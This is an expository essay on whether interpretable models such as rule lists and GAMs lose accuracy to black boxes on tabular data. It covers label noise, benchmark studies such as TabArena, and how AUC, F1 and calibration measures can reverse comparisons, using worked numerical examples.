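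Semenova, Rudin and Parr concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real data and algorithms. For neural networks, even the size of the Rashomon set usually can't be determined. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the exact set generally intractable to compute and studies only the good models that repeated training produces. A more practical test is to compare several standard algorithms. If they perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

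### What noisy labels change

Rudin's explanation for why large Rashomon sets are common is noise in the labels. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how it could lead to simpler models in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's error harder to estimate. Take a model that is wrong on 10% of cases. If someone flips 20% of the labels at random, it is wrong on 26%, and the variance of its loss on a single case rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19. Estimating the error equally precisely now takes about twice as many cases.
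2. Performance on the training cases becomes a worse guide to performance on new ones, so flexible models overfit more.
3. The analyst notices this by testing on held-out cases and switches to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, this kind of testing selected shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one. The researchers found this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under some assumptions. Among so many good models, an even simpler one may exist.

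Only the third step compares simple models with complex ones. A high Rashomon ratio among shallow trees means that many of them are nearly as good as the best shallow tree, which may itself be worse than a black box. The third step also depends on the amount of data. Noise raises estimation error, but more cases lower it, and the analyst can then use a complex model again without too much error. A simpler model also isn't necessarily readable. Noise reduced the number of trees that testing selected for boosted models too, but a boosted model with fewer trees can still be a black box.

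More direct evidence comes from an experiment on 12 datasets. The researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels and counted all the good trees of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like this one, and that they lack tight mathematical bounds for it.

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, later worked out how much simplification to expect. Suppose noise flips each label with probability ρ, which is below one half. A model with risk L on the clean labels is wrong on a noisy label if it was right and the label flipped, or if it was wrong and the label stayed the same. Its risk on noisy labels is therefore

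ρ(1 − L) + (1 − ρ)L = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

The term ρ is the same for every model, so noise shrinks all differences in risk by the factor 1 − 2ρ. Noise doesn't change CORELS's penalty of λ per rule. Minimising risk plus penalty on noisy labels therefore selects the same model as minimising it on clean labels with a larger penalty of λ / (1 − 2ρ) per rule.

In the earlier invented example, with λ = 0.002 and clean labels, CORELS selected list D (12 rules, 10% errors) over list C (8 rules, 11% errors). If 30% of the labels flip, the effective penalty is 0.002 / 0.4 = 0.005. The total is then 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15 for C and 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 for D, so CORELS would select C.

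Noise also enlarges the Rashomon set. The error rate of list B, which has 4 rules, is four percentage points higher than D's on clean labels but only 1.6 points higher on the noisy ones. With a margin of two points, B is in the set only when the labels are noisy.

Boner and colleagues tested the formula on eight datasets about rearrest and credit, with up to 30% of the labels flipped. As predicted, the best trees had fewer leaves as noise increased. On the rearrest data, accuracy on the cleaner test labels stayed very stable even as the trees shrank. The theorem is more limited because it assumes that every label is equally likely to flip and averages over all possible outcomes of the noise, whereas a developer has only one noisy dataset.

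The same arithmetic shows why noise alone can't eliminate the loss of accuracy. If a network is three points more accurate than the best readable list on clean labels, it is still 1.2 points more accurate when 30% of the labels flip. In the example of odd and even counts, the same noise cuts the network's lead over shallow trees from 50 points to 20. With enough data, a developer could detect either remaining gap.

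Which gap matters depends on where the noise comes from. If a borrower defaults because of an unforeseeable illness, the smaller gap, measured on noisy labels, is the relevant one, because the noisy outcome is what the lender has to predict. If clerks have recorded some diagnoses wrongly, the relevant gap is the full three points, because patients' treatment depends on the disease they actually have. Boner and colleagues prove that whenever noise makes the best penalised model simpler, that model also fits the clean labels less well.

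Simple models can also do well without noise. Handwritten digits have almost no label noise, yet nearly any method classifies them well because the classes are far apart. According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, there are few good models when a complicated function determines the labels without any noise. A finished black box is such a function, so a simple model trained to imitate it will usually lose accuracy, even where a simple model trained on the real labels would not.

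Rudin states both conditions in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*: there must be enough noise to produce many good models, and the simpler class must be able to represent the complex one well enough. Data on rearrest and credit seem to meet both. In slides for their paper, Boner and colleagues list trees with 4 to 10 leaves that match black-box accuracy on all eight of their datasets.

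## How large is the gap on tabular benchmarks?

In theory, a readable model should lose accuracy under certain conditions, but only experiments can show how often this happens and how large the loss is. Several teams have compared readable models with black boxes on large collections of tabular datasets. Some conclude that black boxes are usually more accurate, others that there is no strict trade-off. Much of the disagreement is about whether GAMs count as readable.

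### How additive models work

For a task with two classes, a GAM computes

log-odds = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the positive class. Each x is a feature, β is a constant, and each f is a curve that the algorithm learns from the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

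Suppose a GAM predicts death from pneumonia and has a constant of −2.0. For one patient, an age of 70 adds 0.9, low blood pressure adds 0.6 and a normal temperature subtracts 0.3. The total is −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 31%. A doctor can see that low blood pressure multiplies this patient's odds of dying by about 1.8 (e to the power 0.6), as it would for any other patient.

This is also a GAM's weakness. If two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together, each drug's term has to be zero, so the terms also add up to zero for a patient who takes both. Developers can fix this by adding a term for the pair, which they display as a coloured grid. A table with 46 features has 1,035 possible pairs, so the algorithm keeps only the most useful few. GAMs usually don't model combinations of three or more features, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*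 (2026) notes that they lose performance on datasets where such combinations dominate.

The original GAMs used splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. The fitting algorithm minimises the training loss plus a penalty for roughness, so that the curve doesn't follow every data point. In *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) explain that splines are often too smooth for real data and describe several more flexible ways to learn the curves.

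The most widely tested is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. Boosting builds a model out of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors that the earlier trees left. In ordinary boosting, one tree can ask about age and then about blood pressure, so the score ends up depending on combinations that nobody can plot. An EBM restricts each tree to a single feature:

1. Start with the same prediction for everyone.
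2. Fit a tiny tree to the current errors using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of its output to that feature's curve.
3. Do the same for each of the other features in turn, then go back to the first. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Find the pairs of features that best explain the remaining errors, and fit terms for a few of them in the same way.

All the trees that use age add up to one step-shaped curve, so thousands of trees reduce to one plot per feature. The GAM with pairwise terms that did well on Caruana's pneumonia data was an early version of this method.

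A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network, which maps one number to another, and adds up the outputs. Training adjusts all the small networks together. A plot of a small network's output over the range of its feature shows everything that network can do, so nobody has to understand its weights. The model's inventors also designed a special unit for jagged curves. GAMI-Net, a related design, adds pairwise terms and constrains them so that they don't absorb effects that belong to single features. IGANN (interpretable generalised additive neural network) starts from a linear model and bends its straight lines by boosting with small networks. All three are neural classifiers that a person can follow part by part, so whether interpretability reduces a network's accuracy on tabular data depends largely on how often additive curves are enough.

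A GAM's curves describe the model exactly, but they aren't the only possible account of the data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), different GAM algorithms gave different insights into the same datasets. Another GAM might therefore show a doctor a different curve for the same patients.

An ordinary boosted model can beat an EBM for reasons other than interactions between features. The LessWrong essay *model depth as panacea and obfuscator* constructs five artificial datasets on which deeper trees win without such interactions, and shows how to close the gap without deepening the shallower trees. In one, the features are ten coin flips and the target is the number of heads plus noise. Each coin contributes separately, so an additive model can represent the pattern perfectly. But a tree with one split can use only one coin, so deeper trees will be ahead if training stops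 too early. The essay still argues that readable models are probably somewhat worse in general, because real features do sometimes interact.

### Models with at most seven parts

*The Non-Linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2022) measures the accuracy gap most directly, but it leaves out GAMs. It uses all 90 two-class datasets in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark (PMLB), a public collection, and allows three kinds of readable model: decision trees with at most seven leaves, logistic regression with at most seven coefficients, and sets of at most seven rules. The limit of seven comes from psychological research on how many items people can hold in short-term memory.

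The black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines, which can separate classes with curved boundaries. The team also trained the trees, rule sets and logistic regressions without a size limit, and counted them as black boxes if they had more than 50 parts. They tuned every model on 75% of each dataset and tested it on the rest.

The best black box had a higher F1 score than the best readable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%). On the other 28, the readable model did at least as well. Most of the gaps were small, though each type of model was far ahead on a few datasets. The black box's lead tended to be larger where a straight boundary separated the classes poorly. It tended to be smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the label, which fits the theory about noise.

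Members of the team later wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* that a readable model could be used without sacrificing accuracy on almost 70% of the study's datasets. In the paper, however, the readable model was less accurate than the black box on 68.89% of the datasets and gave up nothing on only 31%. The article might be roughly right if small losses count as no loss, since the paper says most gaps are small. But the 68.89% includes every black-box lead, however small, so it can't be the source of that claim.

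The 68.89% may overstate how often black boxes are better, because the team picked the best model on each side by its score on the test set. This favours the side with more candidates. Each dataset had three readable models and up to six black boxes. If all nine were equally good, a black box would come first on two thirds of the datasets by luck. With three on each side, it would come first on half. The 68.89% should therefore be compared with a figure between 50% and 67%.

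The same selection inflates the size of the gap. If every model has a true accuracy of 85%, chance typically moves each model's measured accuracy on a 200-case test set by about 2.5 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best of six would score about one point higher on average than the best of three. In practice the effect is smaller, because the models are tested on the same cases and tend to fail on the same ones, but many of the gaps in the study are also small.

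There is still good evidence of a real difference. In a ranking of the individual methods across all 90 datasets, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks did significantly better than the three readable methods. That comparison doesn't involve picking the best method from each group.

Some of the largest gaps may have little relevance to lending or medicine. The team kept both the real and the simulated datasets in PMLB. In a simulated dataset, the label can depend on a combination of features that no model with seven parts can express, as in the example of odd and even counts.

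### Learning from a black box's predictions

Goethals and colleagues also tested whether a black box can help train a readable model. They replaced the training labels with the predictions of the best black box, then trained a small tree, rule set or linear model, called a surrogate, on the new labels. Surrogates often serve as post-hoc explanations, but here the surrogate makes the predictions itself, so it doesn't matter if it sometimes disagrees with the black box.

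A small tree can do better by imitating a black box than by learning from the real labels, probably because the black box can filter out errors in the labels. Suppose 20 patients have nearly identical records, and a clerk has entered the wrong diagnosis for one of them. A good black box will probably predict the same diagnosis for all 20, so the small tree isn't trained on the mistake.

On average, the surrogates did slightly better than the readable models trained on the original labels. The improvement came from the datasets on which the black box had been ahead, and there was no significant difference on the rest. The black boxes still kept most of their lead.

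Even this modest benefit is uncertain. The team picked the best surrogate from five methods but the best ordinary readable model from three, and it again chose the winners on the test set. The two additional surrogate methods were Trepan, which extracts a tree from a black box, and RuleFit, which builds a linear model out of rules. To isolate the benefit of the black box's labels, the team would have had to train all five methods on the original labels as well.

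### When GAMs count as readable

A GAM with one curve per feature exceeds Goethals and colleagues' limit of seven as soon as a table has eight features. Applying the limit can reverse the result. In Caruana's comparison on pneumonia patients, interpretability lowers AUC by 0.006 if logistic regression is the only readable model, and limiting that model to seven coefficients would probably increase the loss. If the GAM with pairwise terms counts as readable, interpretability raises AUC by 0.008, but that GAM has 56 terms, eight times the limit.

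Both choices are defensible. Someone who needs to keep the whole model in mind, such as a doctor working without a computer, needs one close to the limit of seven, while someone auditing a model for mistakes can inspect 56 plots one at a time. The two studies therefore measure the accuracy gap under different requirements, and neither figure applies to interpretable models in general.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They trained 68,500 models, about 245 for each method on each dataset, mostly to search for good settings. This was a major improvement on the earlier study by Zschech and colleagues, which covered 12 datasets and left most models at their default or recommended settings. Several researchers worked on both studies.

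Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data. This contradicts the claim that only a black box can be highly accurate, but because they reject only a strict trade-off, there could still be a small loss on most datasets. One member of the team, Mathias Kraus, also helped develop IGANN, one of the GAMs that performed well. This is no reason to dismiss the result, but developers of a method may know better how to tune it.

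Model settings can change which model performs better in such comparisons. In the paper that introduced IGANN, it outperformed other readable models, including EBMs, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs often did better. They attribute the difference to the earlier experiment setting the number of pairwise terms in the EBM to zero, which removed the part that handles interactions between features.

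Much more evidence comes from researchers who needed a prediction model for their own field. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, searched the academic database Scopus for papers that tested GAMs and neural networks on the same real data, and found 143 papers covering 430 datasets. Neither kind of model was consistently better on the most common metrics, including AUC. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features, although their advantage narrowed over time.

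The effect of dataset size matches what learning theory would predict. But the review can't establish that interpretability causes no loss of accuracy. First, Doohan and colleagues recorded only the best network and the best GAM from each paper, so whichever type had more versions had more chances to score well by luck. Second, most of the networks were standard fully connected ones. If boosted trees would have beaten both the GAM and the network on a dataset, a tie between those two doesn't show how much accuracy is lost to interpretability there.

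### Differences among readable models

Billa and colleagues ran the largest comparison of readable models, but they included no black boxes, so their results can't directly measure the accuracy gap between the two. They also drew on PMLB, but they removed the simulated datasets and kept 79 two-class tasks. They used these tasks to test EBMs, IGANN, logistic regression, ordinary decision trees, optimised decision trees, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class.

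EBMs had a slight advantage in F1 and naive Bayes did poorly. The scores of the other five methods overlapped so much that the researchers could find no stable ranking. They then tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size, class balance and class overlap, to predict which of two methods would do better on it. These predictions were rarely better than assuming the average difference between the two methods held for every dataset. On 137 regression datasets, the ranking was much clearer and predicting from dataset properties worked well.

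The accuracy gap depends on the best readable model for each task, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which model that will be. A study that tries only one or two readable methods will therefore tend to overstate the gap.

In the same experiment, the optimised trees were much smaller than the ordinary ones and predicted only slightly less well, but they took about a hundred times as long to train. This supports the proposal by Crook and colleagues to include computing time in the trade-off.

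On some tasks even a very small model is competitive. The CORELS rule list that matches COMPAS would easily meet the limit of seven, and the article in INSEAD Knowledge cites a similar finding for a model that uses only age and criminal history. COMPAS isn't a well-tuned black box, but even a well-tuned one would probably gain little on this data. The version in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* has 6,172 people, 45.5% of them in the positive class, and just six features, which leave out most of what determines whether someone will be arrested again.

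### Against the strongest black boxes

The black boxes in Goethals's study are no longer the strongest available. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares EBMs with much stronger black boxes. It introduces a benchmark with a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep up to date. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting many kinds of data, including duplicates, very small tables, artificial data and tables made from images. The 51 include both classification and regression tasks.

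For most models, the researchers tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. They also built ensembles by taking a weighted average of the predictions from several versions of the same model. They then rated every model with the Elo system from chess, in which a model gains points for beating others on a dataset. They fixed the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1000.

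| Model | Type | Default | Tuned | Tuned, then ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
| EBM | GAM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 |
| Random forest | Many trees | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 |

If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected share of datasets on which it wins is

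1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the last column, LightGBM is 240 points ahead of the EBM, so it should win on about 80% of datasets. RealMLP is 277 points ahead of the EBM and should win on about 83%. An ensemble of EBMs may be harder to read than a single one because its members can use different pairs of features. If only a single tuned EBM counts as readable, the RealMLP ensemble should beat it on about 87% of datasets.

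The EBM beats the random forest in every column. Random forests were Breiman's main example of an accurate black box and one of the three standard black boxes in Goethals's study. A readable model from the 2010s has overtaken them, but other black boxes have improved even more.

The gap in the table also depends on how much work goes into each model. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM are only four points apart, which is practically a tie. Tuning and ensembling add 326 points to LightGBM but only 90 to the EBM, which opens a clear gap. Comparing models at equal effort is therefore not neutral here, because black boxes can gain more from the same additional work. Even at default settings, though, CatBoost is far ahead of the EBM.

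Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, but not by how much. For each dataset, Erickson and colleagues calculated the percentage by which the best model's error was lower than a given model's. For tasks with two classes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. On average, the best model's error was 14.4% lower than the EBM ensemble's, 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and 6.4% lower than RealMLP's. So if an EBM has an AUC of 0.850, its error is 0.150, and a typical best model would have an error of 0.128 and an AUC of 0.872.

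That best model differs by dataset and is chosen after the results are known. A developer who switched from an EBM to LightGBM could expect a smaller gain. The averages suggest that LightGBM's error is roughly 7% lower, which would raise the AUC in this example from 0.850 to about 0.860. LightGBM wins on most datasets, but usually by a small margin. This fits the pattern that Goethals and colleagues found with weaker interpretable and black-box models.

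### Tabular foundation models

Since 2025, the strongest single models for small and medium-sized tables have been tabular foundation models. One of them, TabPFN, is a large network pretrained on millions of artificial datasets. For a new task, it takes the labelled training cases and the unlabelled new ones as input and predicts the missing labels without adjusting its weights. It never produces a rule for the task that a person could read.

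Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the TabArena leaderboard as it stood in June 2026. These are the best ratings for some of the models:

| Model | Type | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1673 |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1513 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1433 |
| EBM | GAM | 1272 |
| Random forest | Many trees | 1171 |
| Linear or logistic regression | Linear | 962 |

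The gap should be measured against the best black box, TabPFN-3, which is 401 points ahead of the EBM. Without any tuning, TabPFN-3 should beat the EBM on about ten datasets out of eleven. Codesota puts the gap for full interpretability at only about 160 points because it compares the EBM with LightGBM. The EBM is 310 points ahead of the linear models, so a study that counts only linear models as interpretable would find a far larger gap.

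The Elo gap between the EBM and LightGBM was 240 points in 2025 and 161 in 2026. Elo ratings also depend on which other models are compared, and several strong ones were added in between, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that EBMs have improved.

*The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* notes that researchers from the lab behind TabPFN help run TabArena. Its author doesn't suspect wrongdoing but would prefer an independent evaluation. The connection doesn't affect the comparison of EBMs with boosted trees. The EBM's own developers supplied the range of its settings that was tested in the benchmark.

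Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most machine learning algorithms are about equally accurate on tabular data. The TabArena leaderboard is hard to reconcile with that claim. It mostly supports them if they meant that the differences are usually small, but the same models win too consistently for the differences to be luck.

Rudin's narrower claim is that readable models do about as well as black boxes on noisy tables once someone has prepared the features carefully. TabArena doesn't test this, because Erickson and colleagues used the tables largely as they found them. They acknowledge that better features could change the ranking. A black box can often construct a useful combination of the original columns, such as the ratio of debt to income, whereas a GAM may need an analyst to add that ratio as a new column. With that column added, the black box may lose some of its lead.

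## Does the answer change with AUC, F1 or accuracy?

The benchmark studies use different performance measures. TabArena scores two-class tasks by AUC, whereas the 90-dataset study that limited readable models to seven parts relies mainly on F1. The choice of measure can decide the result, because one model can score higher than another on AUC but lower on F1.

### One pair of models, opposite verdicts

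Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a disease. A readable model has a single rule, which is to flag anyone with both a fever and a rash. It flags 12 patients, of whom 8 are ill. That makes 8 true positives, 4 false positives, 2 false negatives and 86 true negatives, so

F1 = (2 × 8) / (2 × 8 + 4 + 2) = 16 / 22 = 0.727

A black box gives every patient a different score. Going down the ten ill patients from the highest score to the lowest, the number of healthy patients who score above each one is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 20. Only the first four ill patients score above 0.5. At that threshold the black box flags 4 patients, all correctly, and misses 6:

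F1 = (2 × 4) / (2 × 4 + 0 + 6) = 8 / 14 = 0.571

The AUC reverses the order. There are 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. The black box ranks 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 10 + 20 = 40 of them wrongly, so its AUC is 860 / 900 = 0.956. The rule has only two scores, flagged and unflagged, which produces many ties:

- The 8 ill patients it flags score above the 86 unflagged healthy patients, which gives 688 correct pairs. They tie with the 4 flagged healthy patients, and those 32 ties count as 16.
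- The 2 ill patients it misses tie with the 86 unflagged healthy patients, and those 172 ties count as 86. They score below the 4 flagged healthy patients, which adds nothing.

The rule's AUC is therefore (688 + 16 + 86) / 900 = 790 / 900 = 0.878.

If the black box's threshold is lowered until it flags 12 patients, it also finds 8 of the ill ones and raises 4 false alarms.

| Measure | One rule | Black box, threshold 0.5 | Black box, lower threshold |
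|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| F1 | 0.727 | 0.571 | 0.727 |
| AUC | 0.878 | 0.956 | 0.956 |

The answer depends on the metric. Interpretability lowers AUC by 0.078, has no effect on accuracy, and raises F1 by 0.156.

### Ties and coarse scores

With the lower threshold, both models make equally good decisions, but the AUC gap remains. The black box gets credit for 70 more pairs than the rule, six from the order of patients within the flagged group and 64 from the order within the unflagged group. If a hospital treats everyone the model flags and nobody else, the order within each group doesn't affect who is treated.

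AUC puts rule lists and small trees at a disadvantage because they produce few distinct scores, which leaves many examples tied. A tree with seven leaves has at most seven different scores, and a rule list that only answers yes or no has two. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that separating a tie in the right direction always raises the AUC. Separating ties at random makes no difference on average, so a model gains only if its finer scores contain real information.

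A readable model can often obtain some of that information with little added complexity. Suppose a second rule divides the 88 unflagged patients into a group of 20 that includes both missed cases and a group of 68 who are all healthy. If the model gives the first group a higher score but still doesn't flag it, F1 stays at 0.727, while the AUC rises to 858 / 900 = 0.953, almost equal to the black box's. GAMs and logistic regression usually avoid the problem because they add up many terms and rarely give two people the same score.

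The black box's finer ranking is valuable when places are limited. If the hospital has five beds and admits the black box's top five patients, four of them will be ill. The rule doesn't rank its 12 patients, and five picked at random would include 3.3 ill patients on average. Here the AUC gap reflects a real disadvantage of the rule.

### The best threshold for F1

The black box's low F1 came from its threshold. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, work out where the threshold should be if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 are positive, and so on for every other score. The formula for F1 can be rewritten as

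F1 = 2TP / (number flagged + number of actual positives)

Flagging one more patient, whose probability of being ill is s, adds 2s on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s exceeds the current F1, so the best threshold is half the highest F1 the model can reach.

For the black box, that is 0.727 / 2 = 0.364. Half of the eight patients ranked after its first four are ill, so their calibrated scores would be about 0.5, and in this case slightly lower. One of the next seven patients is ill, which implies scores of about 0.14. A threshold of 0.364 falls between these two groups and flags exactly 12 patients.

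Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold for a calibrated model is never above 0.5, and it is lower for any model that makes mistakes. Using the usual threshold of 0.5 can therefore understate a model's F1. This doesn't affect the one-rule model, because its only calibrated scores are 8/12 = 0.667 and 2/88 = 0.023, and every threshold between them gives the same decisions. Having only two scores lowers the model's AUC but makes its F1 less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

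*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that ranking cases by their true probabilities gives the best possible F-measure, a general version of F1 that can weight precision and recall differently, as long as the threshold is right. Changing the order of cases above the threshold doesn't change the F-measure, so a score can reach the best value without a perfect ranking. The rule can therefore match the black box's best F1 with a much lower AUC.

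Tuning the threshold doesn't always close the gap in F1 between classifiers. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes an artificial dataset of 100,000 cases on which the best possible F1 is 67.5%. The best classifier reached 58.0% without a tuned threshold. After tuning, two support vector machines reached the maximum, but logistic regression reached only 56.5% because the true probabilities didn't follow the linear pattern it assumes.

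Researchers can also have every model flag the same number of cases. *VAE-Inf* (2026) sets each threshold so that the share of cases flagged equals the share of positives, which is 0.17% in its credit card fraud data. In the medical example, each model would flag 10 patients. The black box would find 7 of the 10 ill patients, for an F1 of 0.70. The rule would have to drop two of its 12 patients at random, so its F1 would average 0.667. Across these comparisons of the same two models, the rule has had a higher F1 than the black box, an equal one, and now a lower one.

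Maximising F1 can also lead to strange decisions. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a model has no information and gives everyone the same score, flagging everyone maximises expected F1. In the example this gives an F1 of 20 / 110 = 0.18, whereas flagging nobody gives zero. They also show that the decision that maximises F1 for one case depends on the other cases in its batch. A patient's treatment could therefore depend on who else was tested that day, which a doctor is unlikely to want. For example, a case with a probability of 0.1 should be flagged if it has the highest score in its batch, but not if it is in a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5.

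### Rare positives

Accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare. In the example, a model that flags nobody is 90% accurate, only four points below the two real models. If 99% of cases were negative, it would be 99% accurate, as *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* points out. In *Bridging the Gap*, Tsoi, Candon and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to maximise accuracy on mammography data in which 2.3% of cases were positive. The network was 97% accurate but had an F1 of zero, which means it found none of the positive cases.

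F1 reveals such failures, but it also changes with the share of positive cases. Suppose the hospital now tests 10 ill and 900 healthy patients, and the rule flags the same proportion of each group as before. It now raises 40 false alarms, and its F1 falls from 0.727 to 16 / 58 = 0.276. If the black box still raises no false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, it keeps its F1 of 0.571 and now scores higher than the rule. The rule's AUC is still 0.878. Neither model has changed, so an F1 gap on one dataset is a poor guide to the gap where the disease is rarer.

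The result also depends on which class researchers call positive. If they treat "healthy" as the positive class, the rule's F1 is 172 / 178 = 0.966 and the black box's at a threshold of 0.5 is 180 / 186 = 0.968, so the black box scores slightly higher. Lipton and colleagues consider this asymmetry a problem wherever both kinds of error are serious, as in classifying tumours as benign or malignant.

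Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so it doesn't require choosing one class as positive. It is 0.847 for the rule and 0.770 for the black box at a threshold of 0.5. The rule's lead is half as large as with ordinary F1, because the two models do almost equally well on the healthy class. Readers therefore can't compare a gap in macro F1 from one paper with a gap in ordinary F1 from another.

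Macro F1 also distorts results when there are many labels. Lipton and colleagues studied the tagging of biomedical articles with 26,853 subject labels, many of them very rare. If a model loses the features that predict a rare label, the threshold that maximises macro F1 makes the model assign that label often, which the average over all labels can hide.

Billa and colleagues report that optimised decision trees are especially sensitive to class imbalance. One likely reason is that the algorithm, like CORELS, penalises size, in this experiment by at least 0.01 per leaf. If 2% of cases are positive, a new leaf must identify at least half of them, with no false alarms, to offset its penalty. Otherwise the tree with the best penalised score may label every case negative. The poor performance on positive cases would then come from the training objective, and giving more weight to errors on those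 cases could improve it without making the tree harder to read.

### Is AUC misleading when positives are rare?

Many researchers replace the AUC with the area under the precision-recall curve when positives are rare. This curve shows how precision changes as a lower threshold raises recall. A common way to estimate the area is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each positive case. In the example, the area is 0.776 for the black box and 0.553 for the rule. The black box scores higher, as it does with AUC, but the gap is 0.222 instead of 0.078.

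McDermott and colleagues explain the difference with a pair of formulas. Let t be the score of a positive case, and let FPR(t), the false positive rate, be the share of negative cases that score above t. Then

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scoring above t]

Both formulas average over the positive cases. The division in the second formula gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where few cases score higher. Suppose a change to the black box moves an ill patient above the healthy patient ranked just ahead. This always raises the AUC by 1/900. It raises the precision-recall area by 0.0167 for the fifth ill patient in the ranking, but by only 0.0011 for the tenth.

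The rule's ties therefore affect the two measures differently. About 91% of its AUC deficit comes from ties among the patients it doesn't flag, while about 73% of its deficit in precision-recall area comes from ties among those it flags.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make the best-known case for the precision-recall curve in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. The ROC curve, whose area is the AUC, plots recall against the false positive rate. They argue that people misread it on imbalanced data because a low false positive rate looks more reassuring than it is. If one person in 1,000 is ill, a test with a false positive rate of 1% gives 999 false positives among 100,000 people and finds at most 100 who are ill.

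*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the AUC for this reason. It also rejects the area under the precision-recall curve, because that measure fixes the recall first, while the paper aims to find as many positives as possible while limiting the share of false alarms. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) covers methods that predict missing links in networks. It found that the AUC and the precision-recall area often ranked these methods differently on imbalanced test sets, and it recommends the precision-recall area.

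McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better metric than the AUC whenever positives are rare. They found 424 papers that make the claim, 167 of them without a citation. Of the other 257, 135 cite only papers that don't make it. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues also defend the ROC curve on imbalanced data, using simulations and a case study. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which gives guidance for medical models, finds no grounds for calling the AUC misleading. It adds that the precision-recall curve doesn't directly account for true negatives, and that errors on a rare class don't necessarily matter more.

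Critics have also attacked the AUC by comparing it with accuracy. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) argues that one such critique is wrong to treat accuracy as the gold standard, and that several of the critique's complaints would apply to any metric.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the false-alarm argument is about how people will use the model. McDermott and colleagues themselves recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive and only the top of the ranking matters, for example when a laboratory picks a few molecules for costly tests. They recommend the AUC for cancer screening, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm, and for comparing methods without a particular use in mind. Most benchmarks of readable models and black boxes make this general kind of comparison, so the AUC is a reasonable choice for them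 even when positives are rare.

They also warn that the area under the precision-recall curve can favour groups in which positives are more common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, and repeatedly choosing the version with the largest area made the ranking worse for the group with 1% positives. On real data, including the COMPAS records, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives.

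### Probabilities that people can rely on

Accuracy, F1 and AUC don't measure whether a model's predicted risks are correct, which matters if a doctor wants to know whether a patient's risk is 5% or 30%. Suppose the one-rule model reports a risk of 99% for everyone it flags and 1% for everyone else, when 67% of the flagged patients and 2.3% of the others are actually ill. All three measures stay the same, because the model's decisions and its ranking of patients don't change.

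Two common measures do change. If p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, then

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log loss = average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

With the correct probabilities, the rule has a Brier score of 0.046 and a log loss of 0.172 (lower is better for both). With the overconfident probabilities, these rise to 0.059 and 0.286. Log loss rises more because it heavily penalises confident mistakes.

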